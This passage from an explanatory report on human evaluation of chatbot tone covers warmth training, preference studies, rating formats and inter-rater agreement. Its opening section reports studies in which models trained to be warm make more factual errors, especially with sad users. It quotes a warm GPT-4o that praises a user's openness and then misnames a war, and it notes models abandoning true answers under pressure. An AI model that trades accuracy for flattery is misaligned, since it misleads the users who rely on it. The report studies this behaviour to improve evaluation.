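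They checked in two ways that the models had become warmer. They used an automated score called SocioT Warmth, which uses the old language model GPT-2 to estimate whether a text is more likely to follow words like "My friend said" or "The stranger said". They also collected human ratings, and people rated the trained models' answers as warmer than the originals'. The human ratings matter because *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) found that SocioT agreed with people about which of two replies was more empathetic only 31% of the time. Empathy and warmth aren't identical, but a measure of warmth should agree with people more often than that.

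The models then answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions made more mistakes, and the gap depended on what else the user said:

| Content of the user's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Question only | 7.43 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with admiration for the model | 5.24 |
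| Question with a wrong belief about the answer | 11 |

The expressions of sadness were unrelated to the questions. One was "I'm feeling down about everything lately. Nothing seems to be going right." The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes some of the answers. When the warm GPT-4o was asked for the deadliest war in which the US took no part, its answer began with how special it was that the user felt comfortable sharing. It then incorrectly named the Second World War, adding that the US had played a significant role in it.

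Retraining a model in any style can damage it, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten to be cold and direct. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, which suggests that warmth caused the decline in accuracy. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

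The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 percentage points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. This is the clearest evidence so far that tone can vary independently of a benchmark score, and the case for human evaluation depends on that premise.

The experiment also exposes a gap in human evaluation. A developer who ran only MMLU and GSM8K would have concluded that the training did not harm four of the five models, and one who only asked people how warm the answers seemed would have concluded that it worked. Neither check tests whether a sad user gets a correct answer. Other benchmarks detected the errors because the researchers put the questions in conversational form, asked for free-text answers and added remarks like those real users make. Developers need to use a benchmark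 of that kind for accuracy and human ratings for warmth on the same models.

### Whether warmth or retraining causes the errors

Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth is to blame. A cold rewrite isn't a neutral comparison, they argue in effect, because it changes the style too. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on a larger set of similar conversations, once with warm rewrites and once with the original replies left as they were. Both versions got worse. On the three question sets that measure factual accuracy in both studies, their results work out as follows:

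| Model | Average change, original replies (points) | Average change, warm replies (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.0 | −5.3 |
| All three | −6.3 | −5.9 |

If training on unaltered replies does as much harm as training on warm ones, the harm comes from the retraining itself. The researchers suggest that long, casual conversations prepare models poorly for short factual questions. When they retrained the models on examples that resembled the tests, warm replies barely reduced factual accuracy.

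Differences in model size and the amount of training data may explain why the two findings differ. The cold-style control covered only models with at least 32 billion parameters, and those models held up well under retraining. Shi and colleagues tested only small models, which may lose abilities more easily, as Llama-8b did on MMLU in the earlier study. They also used almost ten times as many conversations. It is plausible that most of the damage comes from retraining itself in small models and from warmth in large ones. Training a large model on the unaltered replies would settle the question, but neither team did this.

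Warmth also did harm that the factual questions didn't measure. One of the tests, a measure of honesty, checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. After training on warm replies that resembled the tests, all three small models scored 9 to 23 points lower on it. Versions trained to match their tone to the task, for example by being firm with a user who was wrong, scored 7 to 29 points higher than the warm ones. So developers may be able to limit the harm by teaching a model when to be warm.

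### Human-like language

A friendly manner often makes a model sound more like a person, and developers commonly assume that users want this. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky tested the assumption with a score called HumT, which compares how likely GPT-2 thinks a text is after "He said" or "She said" and after "It said":

HumT = log (probability after "he said" or "she said" / probability after "it said")

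On the measure of human-like tone, a greeting gets a positive score and a piece of computer code a negative one. In models' answers, human-like tone correlated much more strongly with social closeness (0.87) than with warmth (0.45). Human-like tone and warmth are therefore related but far from interchangeable, since a sentence like "I told you that already" sounds human but isn't warm.

The researchers applied the score to more than 400,000 examples from five collections of human preferences and usage. In all five, the answers people preferred were, on average, less human-like, less warm and more distant than the ones they rejected. The difference in human-likeness was largest in PRISM, a collection of choices by about 1,500 people from 75 countries, where preferred answers were 4% less human-like. Greetings were the only exception among the topics in PRISM, and that difference wasn't statistically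 significant.

These are correlations, and the compared answers came from different models, so people may have preferred the better model, whose answers happened to sound less human. In one published pair, the prompt is a question about the model's age. The weak model's answer is that it is 30 years old, while the better model's answer is that it is an AI. In another pair, one model's answer is a request for clarification, while GPT-4's answer contains the code.

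A small experiment comes closer to isolating tone. The researchers retrained one model to sound less human, then showed people both versions' answers to 500 prompts side by side. People preferred the less human-like answer 40% of the time and the original 36%, a difference that was not significant. Some participants liked the original for being friendly and personable. Others found the new version more concise, or objected to a machine apologizing when it can't feel anything. On this evidence, users don't generally favor human-like language in everyday requests, and some dislike it. It is still uncertain whether most people would choose less of it, all else equal.

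### The reaction when GPT-4o disappeared

The protests of August 2025 seem to show the opposite preference. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT as each account received GPT-5, with no transition period (Willison, 2025). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that credited GPT-4o with a warmth and understanding that "felt... human". Within about a day, OpenAI promised to restore the model for paying users.

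OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It reported that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. The share understates the model's appeal, because free users couldn't select it. OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

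The protest may conflict with the HumT study because the protesters were a small and unusual group. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest and found that they came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. A few hundred people could hold this preference strongly even if hundreds of thousands of comparisons showed a weak preference the other way.

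The protesters objected to more than a change of tone. They had lost a model they paid for, and no one had consulted them. Posts in Lai's sample complained about broken workflows and the loss of choice, and some people would presumably have protested whatever the replacement sounded like. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from the following eight months and found that people's reasons for keeping GPT-4o included value built up over long use and doubts that the newer models could adequately replace it.

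It is harder to say whether the later models really were less warm. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested GPT-4o and two other models on 14 emotionally difficult conversations and used a language model to score their replies. All three models averaged between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10 for empathy. The newest was better at recognising a crisis but more willing to give risky advice, and the paper concludes that users mistook this shift for lost empathy. The evidence doesn't support so firm a conclusion, because no people rated the replies, the newest model was the small GPT-5-mini, and every model had been told to be warm. Surge's human evaluators, who compared the main chat models, did notice a difference.

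A four-week experiment helps explain how users can become attached to a manner that has little appeal in a single comparison. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of one Llama model to make five versions. These ranged from a cold, formal version to one that joked, described feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. Each of the 2,028 UK adults in the study talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

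Participants rated the sociable versions 7.4 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones and 5.4 points more likeable, but no more helpful. They liked moderate sociability best and reacted against too much. If people choosing between two answers to a practical question mainly judge helpfulness, friendliness would do little to get an answer chosen, and pleasantries that take up space could make people less likely to choose it. This fits the HumT results, although the Kirk study didn't ask people to choose between answers.

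The appeal of the sociable versions also faded while attachment to them grew. Their lead in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Over the same month, participants became sadder about their conversations ending, and it happened faster with the sociable versions. Someone who had talked to GPT-4o every day for a year could therefore miss it badly without rating its answers much higher than another model's. Surge's evaluators saw anonymous replies in one or two conversations each, so their votes couldn't have measured that kind of loss.

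## How to put the question to raters

What a human evaluation measures depends on the question raters answer and on what they see when answering. Researchers mostly choose between two formats. On a rating scale, a rater scores one model response by itself, for example from 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, a rater says which of two responses is better, sometimes with the option of a tie.

### Rating scales

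For HELM Instruct (2024), Zhang and colleagues had raters score each answer by itself, from 1 to 5, on each of five qualities. They used a rating scale because, they argued, comparisons give only relative results. GPT-4's Chatbot Arena rating at the time, 1162, placed it above weaker models but didn't show whether it made things up in 1% of its answers or in 50%.

The scores showed how the models differed and how much room they had to improve. GPT-4 was strongest on helpfulness and completeness, while Anthropic's Claude v1.3 led, often narrowly, on understandability and harmlessness. Many models scored close to a perfect 5 for understandability but lower for helpfulness and conciseness. Those models are now obsolete, and today's would probably score so near the top of the scale that their ratings would hardly differ.

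Raters also use the same scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, found that raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and that the share of each rater's scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. If the most lenient rater scored only model A and the strictest scored only model B, A would lead by 1.35 points even if the two were equally good. Researchers can prevent this by having every rater score both models, or by assigning raters to models at random and using many of them.

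### Pairwise comparisons

A strict rater and a lenient one can agree on which of two answers is better. Seeing both answers together also helps raters apply the same standard to each. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators mark errors in machine translations. When the same error appeared in two Chinese-to-English translations, they marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them side by side. Both methods gave stable rankings of the translation systems, so the extra consistency matters most for judging individual answers.

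Lawyers also did better with comparisons. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either scored the three answers against a detailed rubric or compared them in pairs. The 51 lawyers picked the better answer in 67% of comparisons, but their rubric scores ranked it higher only 54% of the time (chance would be 50%). The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 for a rubric score.

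This result overstates the advantage of comparisons in general. The better answers were usually longer, and a follow-up with the lengths reversed suggested that about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better answers was associated with length. Longer legal work may be better, or the lawyers may have used length as a shortcut for judging quality. The rubrics were also long checklists, so the study doesn't show that comparisons work better than a simple five-point question.

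A comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good or why a rater preferred one. Raters can indicate how strong their preference is by choosing from "much better", "slightly better" and "about the same". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used such a scale and asked ten people to repeat their judgments three days later. They preferred the same answer again in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first said "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better", though these groups are too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. Some of the changed judgments may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

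A scale with an even number of points removes ties, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, so even people who see no difference have to choose. Many Prolific participants, for example, declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety when they had that option. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, instead split the tie into "both good" and "both bad", which gives some of the information a rating would.

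Comparing every pair of answers takes much longer as the number of answers grows. Eight answers need eight ratings but 28 comparisons, because n answers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. When Popp and colleagues tried both methods on eight texts, the ratings took 26 minutes on average and the comparisons took 61. Three of the five people who made comparisons found the task tedious or exhausting, and some started skimming. They had to answer questions on ten qualities for each pair, which explains part of the difference from the lawyers, who answered one question about each of three pairs.

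Researchers can have raters compare only some of the possible pairs. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection of 334 survey responses that people had compared for how much fear of immigration each expressed. The collection contains 6,489 of the 55,611 possible pairs. The paper also cites several earlier studies in which comparisons gave more robust rankings of texts than direct ratings did.

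### When the two formats disagree

The format can change the verdict. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and pairwise choices for 500 pairs of answers from a small model. They counted the higher-rated answer as the winner and compared it with the pairwise choice:

| Result | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Both formats gave the same verdict | 41% |
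| One format gave a tie, the other a winner | 45% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14% |

When ratings and pairwise choices both produced a winner, it was the same answer about two-thirds of the time. The answers in a pair came from the same model and were often close in quality, so the two formats would probably agree more about very different models. The disagreement still affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues used each kind of judgment to train a system that picked the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results in pairs, the system trained on pairwise choices raised the model's win rate by 11 percentage points, and the system trained on ratings raised it by 5. When people rated the results instead, the gains were about 4 points for the system trained on pairwise choices and about 5 for the one trained on ratings.

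Pairwise comparison suits a developer choosing between two versions, while a rating scale suits someone who wants to know whether a version is good enough, or how many people dislike it. Hosking and colleagues combined the two by showing raters two answers together but having them score each separately.

### Why one overall score mixes qualities

An overall score or a vote for the better answer doesn't show how raters weighed different qualities. In Hosking and colleagues' study, factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did. A model that stopped refusing reasonable requests but made more things up could therefore get a higher score.

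A question about a single quality can have the same problem. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Repeating the question won't reveal this, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will answer consistently. Researchers have to ask raters how they understood the word.

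Adding questions helps only if raters can tell the qualities apart. Participants in Popp and colleagues' study received written definitions of readability, fluency, understandability and comprehensibility, but still found them circular and redundant. In interviews, 45% said they struggled to judge whether a text was honest, partly because they couldn't know the model's intent. Three or four clearly different questions are probably more informative than ten overlapping ones.

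Detailed questions can also influence the overall judgment by drawing attention to particular qualities. In the speech study, raters submitted their overall choice before seeing the detailed questions and could not change it afterwards.

### Writing the questions

These invented questions show how better wording can narrow what raters are judging:

| Quality | Poor wording | Better wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
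| Helpfulness | How helpful was the answer? | How far did the answer get you with what you wanted to do? |
| Neutrality | Was the answer biased? | Which side of the death penalty debate, if either, did the answer favour? |
| Tone | Was the answer friendly and professional? | How friendly or unfriendly did the answer seem? |

The poor helpfulness question leaves "helpful" undefined. The better one suits practical tasks, but a rater who wanted comfort would need a different question, such as how much the answer made them feel understood. Asking whether an answer is "biased" sounds like an accusation, and two raters who saw opposite slants would both say yes. The poor tone question asks about two qualities at once, so a rater who found the answer friendly but unprofessional cannot answer accurately.

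Each point on the scale also needs a description, so that two raters who choose a 4 mean roughly the same thing:

| Score | Helpfulness | Neutrality | Tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No further than before | Argued for keeping the death penalty | Hostile, as if it disliked me |
| 2 | A little way, with most still to find out | Gave both sides but made keeping it sound better | Cold, with no interest in me |
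| 3 | About halfway | Made neither side sound better | Neither friendly nor unfriendly |
| 4 | Most of the way, with a few gaps | Gave both sides but made abolishing it sound better | Friendly, as if it wished me well |
| 5 | All the way, so I could act on it | Argued for abolishing the death penalty | Very friendly, like a close friend |

A high score is best only for helpfulness. The best neutrality score is in the middle of the scale. Since opposite slants can cancel out in an average, researchers should report how many raters chose each point on the scale. For tone, the best score depends on the user. People in the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues liked moderate sociability best, so researchers should ask separately whether the answer was too friendly, not friendly enough or about right.

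Raters also need a "can't tell" option outside the scale. *Play Favorites* (2025) measured completeness on a scale with well-described points, such as "less than half of the necessary information and detail is present". But raters could choose the middle point, 3, either because an answer had about half the information or because the right amount was unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding an "I don't know" option to surveys changes the results dramatically, which suggests that many people otherwise give an opinion they don't hold.

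### Collecting and coding open answers

Scores don't show why raters chose them, so researchers also ask for reasons in writing or in an interview. In the study by Popp and colleagues, people seldom used the comment boxes unless a supervisor reminded them, and the interviews gave deeper insights. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared spoken and typed answers in 252 interviews that an AI conducted on a commercial platform. Spoken answers had more than three times as many words but only 28% more themes, and 55% of participants said they would rather type. For a large study, a specific written question such as "Which words made you choose that score?" may be enough.

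Researchers turn the answers into data by building a codebook, a list of themes with a definition and an example for each. They can take some themes from the research question and add others after reading a sample of answers, as Popp and colleagues did. For instance, the theme "explains what the user already knows" might cover a complaint that an answer defined flour for a professional baker, but not a complaint that an answer was too long.

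Two people then apply the codebook independently, without knowing which model each comment is about. They measure how often they agree, discuss their disagreements, and rewrite any definition that caused confusion. After changing a definition, they have to recode the earlier comments with it.

The report should state how many people were asked and how many mentioned each theme. "Nineteen of 200 users complained about unwanted explanations" is more informative than a vivid quotation, which could represent one user or a hundred. The count is a minimum, since some people will have noticed the explanations without mentioning them.

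### Blinding and order

Blinding matters because people judge the same words differently when they think a machine wrote them. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe an earlier experiment in which AI wrote all the replies but the researchers randomly labelled some of them as human. Participants rated the replies labelled human as more empathetic. However, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that people still rated AI replies as more compassionate than human replies when they knew who had written them.

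Even with the names removed, raters may recognize a model by its formatting, such as GPT-4o's emojis. Researchers can check for this by asking raters at the end to guess which model they saw. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

Order can affect judgments too, so a program should randomise which answer appears on the left or comes first. Otherwise a habit of favouring the first answer would look like a preference for one model. The order of the questions should also vary, except where one question has to come first so that the others don't influence how raters answer it.

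### Rating an answer and choosing its source

Blinded ratings don't show what people will choose when they know the source. Wenger and colleagues studied this choice in four experiments. In the first three, participants imagined a series of situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. For each situation, they chose whether a human or an AI would reply, then read and rated a reply from that source. In the fourth, participants described situations from their own lives and later received replies to up to two of them.

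| Experiment | Participants | Chose a human | AI's lead in rated empathy (7-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: imagined situations | 152 | 57% | 0.89 |
| 2: imagined situations | 196 | 58% | 0.83 |
| 3: imagined situations, selected human replies | 195 | 62% | 0.18 |
| 4: participants' own situations | 148 | 58% | 0.26 |

(The figure for the first experiment combines empathy with related qualities, such as how comforted people felt.)

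The two measures concern different things, although the researchers call this result a paradox. Participants rated the words of a reply after reading it, but chose a source before seeing any words. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron suggests that a person might accept less empathetic words from a best friend because the relationship matters more. But the humans in this study were strangers, so the preference for them doesn't depend on a relationship. A quarter of the participants in the first experiment chose the AI most of the time.

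A company needs ratings to improve the wording of its assistant's replies, but to find out whether people will turn to the assistant for comfort, it has to let them choose between labelled sources.

### Topics and conversations

With fixed topics, every model gets the same prompts, so differences in the ratings come from the models. But raters have to imagine wanting the answer. Raters who choose their own topics know what they wanted, but a model may do well because its users happened to ask easy questions. Randomly assigning raters to models makes this unlikely in a large study.

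Wenger and colleagues first used imagined situations because people would find it hard to supply 20 suitable experiences of their own. Their last experiment asked for only six real experiences, and people preferred a human about as often as before. The preference therefore doesn't seem to depend on whether the situation was real. It is harder to compare how much higher people rated the AI's replies, because different people wrote the human ones.

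Researchers also have to decide whether to show single answers or whole conversations. HELM Instruct used only the first message of each dialogue in its data, which kept the task short and identical for every model. But raters need a whole conversation to notice a habit that grates with repetition, such as praising every question. Whole conversations make the comparison less controlled, because each model's first reply affects what the user says next. One compromise is to give both models the same earlier conversation and compare only their next replies, although the rater then has to judge a conversation that somebody else had.

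### A protocol from start to finish

Suppose a company is testing a new version of its assistant, and a few testers complain that it talks down to them. The company wants to know whether users find it condescending. The figures in this example are invented.

The researchers first define an assistant as condescending if the user feels that it treats them as less capable than they are. A correction, a refusal or a blunt reply doesn't count unless it has that effect. Because some people will find any assistant condescending, the researchers also decide to test the current version as well as the new one, so they can tell whether the new version has made the problem worse.

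After a conversation, each user answers an open question: "How would you describe the way the assistant spoke to you?" This comes first so that the researchers don't put the idea of condescension into anyone's head. The main question then appears in random order among others about clarity, friendliness and helpfulness: "Did you feel that the assistant talked down to you?" The options are:

1. No, and I can't see why anyone would.
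2. No, but I can see why someone might.
3. Yes, but it didn't bother me.
4. Yes, and it bothered me.
5. Yes, so much that I would avoid using it again.

The researchers will count anyone who chooses 3, 4 or 5 as having felt talked down to. They will also ask those users which words gave them that feeling.

In a pilot, 30 users read respectful, condescending and blunt versions of the same advice and explain their ratings aloud. The condescending version should score high and the blunt one low. If both score high, the question is partly measuring bluntness, and the researchers have to rewrite it. Another 200 users try the current version of the assistant, and about 10% feel talked down to. The company decides that a rise to 15% would be worth fixing. About 700 users per version would give an 80% chance of detecting that rise, so the researchers recruit 750 per version from the assistant's actual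 users.

A program randomly assigns each user to only one version, because a comparison would show which version seems more condescending but not how many people would feel talked down to in ordinary use. Both versions have the same name and layout, and users don't know there are two. Users ask about a subject they already know something about, since needless explanations are most noticeable there, and the researchers ask them to send at least four messages.

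The researchers publish their exclusion rules before collecting any data. They will remove people who fail an attention check before the conversation, take part twice or lose the connection because of a technical fault. They won't remove people who stop early, because the assistant's manner may have driven them away. They will also report how many users of each version left without giving a rating. Precise rules prevent researchers from choosing exclusions that favour the result they want. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, by contrast, removed 151 of 972 judgments for reasons that included "other abnormal annotator behaviors", which is too vague to rule out such choices.

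They also fix in advance what will count as a yes. They will calculate the rise in the share of users who felt talked down to, with a 95% confidence interval:

rise = p₂ − p₁

interval = rise ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares for the current and new versions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of users. If the whole interval is above zero, the answer is yes. If the whole interval is below five percentage points, the answer is no, because any rise is smaller than the company cares about. Any other result leaves the question open.

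After the exclusions, the results are:

| | Current version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users who gave a rating | 702 | 695 |
| Felt talked down to | 71 (10.1%) | 108 (15.5%) |
| Complained that it explained what they already knew | 22 | 61 |
| Complained of praise for a simple question | 21 | 24 |
| Complained of needless advice to see an expert | 17 | 18 |

The share of users who felt talked down to rose by 5.4 percentage points, with an interval from 1.9 to 8.9, so the answer is yes. Most users of the new version, about 84%, still did not feel talked down to. Two people coded the complaints from answers to the follow-up question, without knowing which version each user had tried. Nearly all the extra complaints were about explanations of things the user already knew, so the developers should start with those.

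## Who the raters are and how far they agree

The company in that example could recruit raters from its own users. Many evaluators instead hire them from online panels, whose members sign up for paid studies. An average rating reflects the views of the people who gave it, so readers need to know who those people were and how much they agreed before they can judge its value.

### A sample balanced by age, ethnicity and politics

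On Chatbot Arena, anyone who visits the site can vote, so the votes come from people who like trying out chatbots. HUMAINE, the Prolific study by Petrova and colleagues, tried to improve on this by recruiting 23,404 participants from 22 groups, defined by country together with age, ethnicity or politics. The UK groups, for example, were three age bands, four ethnic categories and the supporters of five parties. One person could belong to several groups. The researchers collected a similar number of comparisons from each group, between 1,848 and 2,636, so that even small groups would provide enough data to study.

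Each participant chose a topic and typed every message once. A program sent it to two of the study's 28 models and showed the replies side by side, without the models' names. After at least three messages, the participant compared the models on five dimensions:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- how smoothly the interaction went
- trust, ethics and safety
- which model was better overall

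Sending the same messages to both models keeps the two conversations similar, but a follow-up may suit only one of them. If one model suggests three recipes and the other asks about allergies, "tell me more about the second one" makes sense only as a reply to the first. Participants also saw the replies appear as the models generated them, so a model's speed may have affected its ratings.

The four specific dimensions came from a pilot in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 measures. Many of those ratings were correlated. For example, the researchers could not separate how well a model did a task from how well it reasoned, so they merged the two.

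Because small groups were over-represented by design, the researchers weighted the results to match the census:

weighted result = sum over groups of (share of population × result in group)

Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons among people under 35, 50% among those aged 35 to 54, and 40% among older people. With equal numbers of raters in each age band, its average win rate is 50%. If the bands make up 25%, 35% and 40% of the population, the win rate weighted by population is 48.5%.

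Weighting corrects only for characteristics that the researchers measured. A 70-year-old who earns money from online studies is probably more at ease with computers than most people of that age. Giving such people more weight doesn't make the sample represent pensioners who avoid computers. HUMAINE also didn't group raters by gender, education or income.

### What the groups disagreed about

Age divided the participants most. The researchers took each model's rank within a group and measured how far it was from the model's overall rank:

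| Characteristic | Average shift in a model's rank |
| --- | --- |
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner despite its modest place on HELM, did better with older participants. A company whose customers are mostly retired could therefore pick the wrong model if it looked only at the overall ranking.

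Part of each shift is due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and could easily swap places. But the groups were similar in size, so chance should affect all three figures about equally and is unlikely to explain why the shift for age is nearly twice as large as the other two.

Older participants also declared more ties. On task performance, the share rose from 32% in the youngest age band to 39% in the oldest. Tie rates differed far more by the quality being rated, at 65% for trust, ethics and safety and 10% for the overall winner. The models may have been equally trustworthy, or the conversations may have given people little evidence to judge by. For example, six turns of chat about football show almost nothing about how a model handles a dangerous request. The researchers recommend testing such qualities with scenarios written to test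 them.

The results cover only short text conversations in two countries. The statistical model also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics can be added together. In the UK, the tie rate for one combination of party and ethnicity differed by 8.5 percentage points from what that assumption predicts. Some combinations had very few observations, though (26 for Black supporters of Reform UK), so the difference could be due to chance.

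The researchers conclude that developers need ratings from a carefully chosen range of people. Their employer, Prolific, sells access to such raters, so it would benefit if developers acted on this conclusion. The researchers have published the data, so others can check the rankings.

### Agreement beyond chance

Averages by group don't show how often two people agree about the same answer. The obvious measure is the percentage of answers on which they agree, but it can mislead. Suppose that two raters read 100 answers and call each one neutral or slanted:

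| | Rater B: neutral | Rater B: slanted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A: neutral | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Rater A: slanted | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 answers, which sounds good. But two people who each call 90% of answers neutral would agree often even if they chose at random. Both would say "neutral" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "slanted" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), for an expected agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of chance-corrected agreement, compares the two figures:

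kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that. A kappa of 0.11 means poor agreement. Of the 18 answers in the table that at least one rater called slanted, both raters called only two slanted. A developer looking for slanted answers to fix would get almost entirely different lists from the two raters.

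Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on how often raters use each label. If each rater had called half the answers neutral and the raters had still agreed on 84, the agreement expected by chance would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68. A low kappa may therefore mean that raters are inconsistent, or that the sample contained too few slanted answers to test them properly. Researchers should include enough answers of each kind and report the full table, or at least the raw agreement next to kappa.

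Cohen's kappa works for two raters who judge the same answers. Most studies have many raters, each of whom sees only some of the answers. Krippendorff's alpha handles this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

On a rating scale, disagreement can be the squared gap between two ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. In this invented example, three raters score the friendliness of four answers, and each answer has at least two ratings:

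| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 5 | |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | | 4 | 4 |
| D | 1 | | 2 |

The average squared gap between ratings of the same answer is 0.67, weighting each answer by its number of ratings. Across all pairs of the nine ratings, it is 3.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67/3.5, or 0.81. The raters often differ by a point, but they clearly agree about which answers are friendly.

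It is hard to guess in advance which qualities people will agree on. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, a study of survey fraud, Xu and Malkin (2026) each rated survey responses on five-point scales. They added ratings of polish and detail because they expected these to be more objective, but they agreed less on polish (alpha = 0.63) and detail (0.47) than on how likely it was that a language model had written the response (0.72).

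### Agreement about tone and clarity

"Vibe-testing" means trying a model on your own tasks and judging the results by feel. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical, and found that 82% had vibe-tested a model. About 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. From the survey and 40 published comparisons, the researchers concluded that vibe-testers adapt both the prompts they try and the standards they judge by.

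They then imitated the practice by rewriting coding problems to suit four imaginary users and having model judges compare the answers from each user's point of view. Judges taking the beginner's view preferred GPT-5.1 to the smaller GPT-OSS-20B 3% of the time on the original problems, 6% after neutral rewording, and 77% when the prompts mentioned the beginner's needs. When the problems were rewritten for an advanced developer, the preference for GPT-5.1 fell from 91% to 58%. If model judges are a fair guide, the preferred model depends on both the user and the wording of the prompt.

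To check the judges, six graduate students compared pairs of answers on behalf of a beginner or an advanced developer. Each student judged 12 pairs, and the study had 32 different pairs in all. The students agreed with each other as follows:

| Quality | Original prompts | Kappa, original prompts | Original prompts, ties excluded | Personalised prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tone and style fit | 98% | 0.94 | 100% | 23% |
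| Consistency with the user's role | 67% | 0.43 | 100% | 37% |
| Fit with the user's workflow | 56% | 0.29 | 75% | 17% |
| Clarity | 49% | 0.20 | 75% | 20% |
| Mental effort needed to read it | 43% | 0.01 | 59% | 37% |
| Awareness of context | 43% | 0.19 | 65% | 20% |

The students agreed almost perfectly about tone but only half the time about clarity, whereas Surge's evaluators often disagreed about tone. The students judged tone by a written description of the user, who wanted either detailed explanations or concise technical answers, rather than by their own taste. Deciding which answer fits a description may be easier than deciding which of two explanations is clearer to someone whose knowledge differs from the rater's.

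Much of the disagreement about clarity was also about when to call a tie. When both students picked a winner, they picked the same one 75% of the time.

The researchers had also chosen easy cases, leaving out long answers and keeping only pairs on which at least two model judges agreed about the overall winner. This selection would raise agreement on any quality closely related to the overall verdict, as tone may have been.

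The sample is too small to support precise figures. On the original prompts, two students judged the same pair of answers in only 35 cases, spread over 15 pairings of students. Each kappa in the table therefore averages values that mostly come from two or three judgments each. All six students judged the same two pairs of answers, and those two account for about half of all such cases across both kinds of prompt, so one unusual pair of answers could change the results a lot.

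On personalised prompts, the students agreed hardly more about tone than about clarity. They found these comparisons exhausting because the answers were longer and the imaginary users had technical preferences that the students did not always understand, and some of them skimmed. The researchers treat these results as inconclusive. The results for the original prompts show that people can agree about tone when they have an explicit description of what the user wants, but not that they generally share a taste in tone.

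### Why raters disagree

Low agreement can come from carelessness, an unclear question or a real difference in taste. Each needs a different remedy, and agreement statistics can't tell them apart. Researchers can do so by asking some people to repeat their ratings and to explain how they understood the question:

| Cause | What it looks like | What to do |
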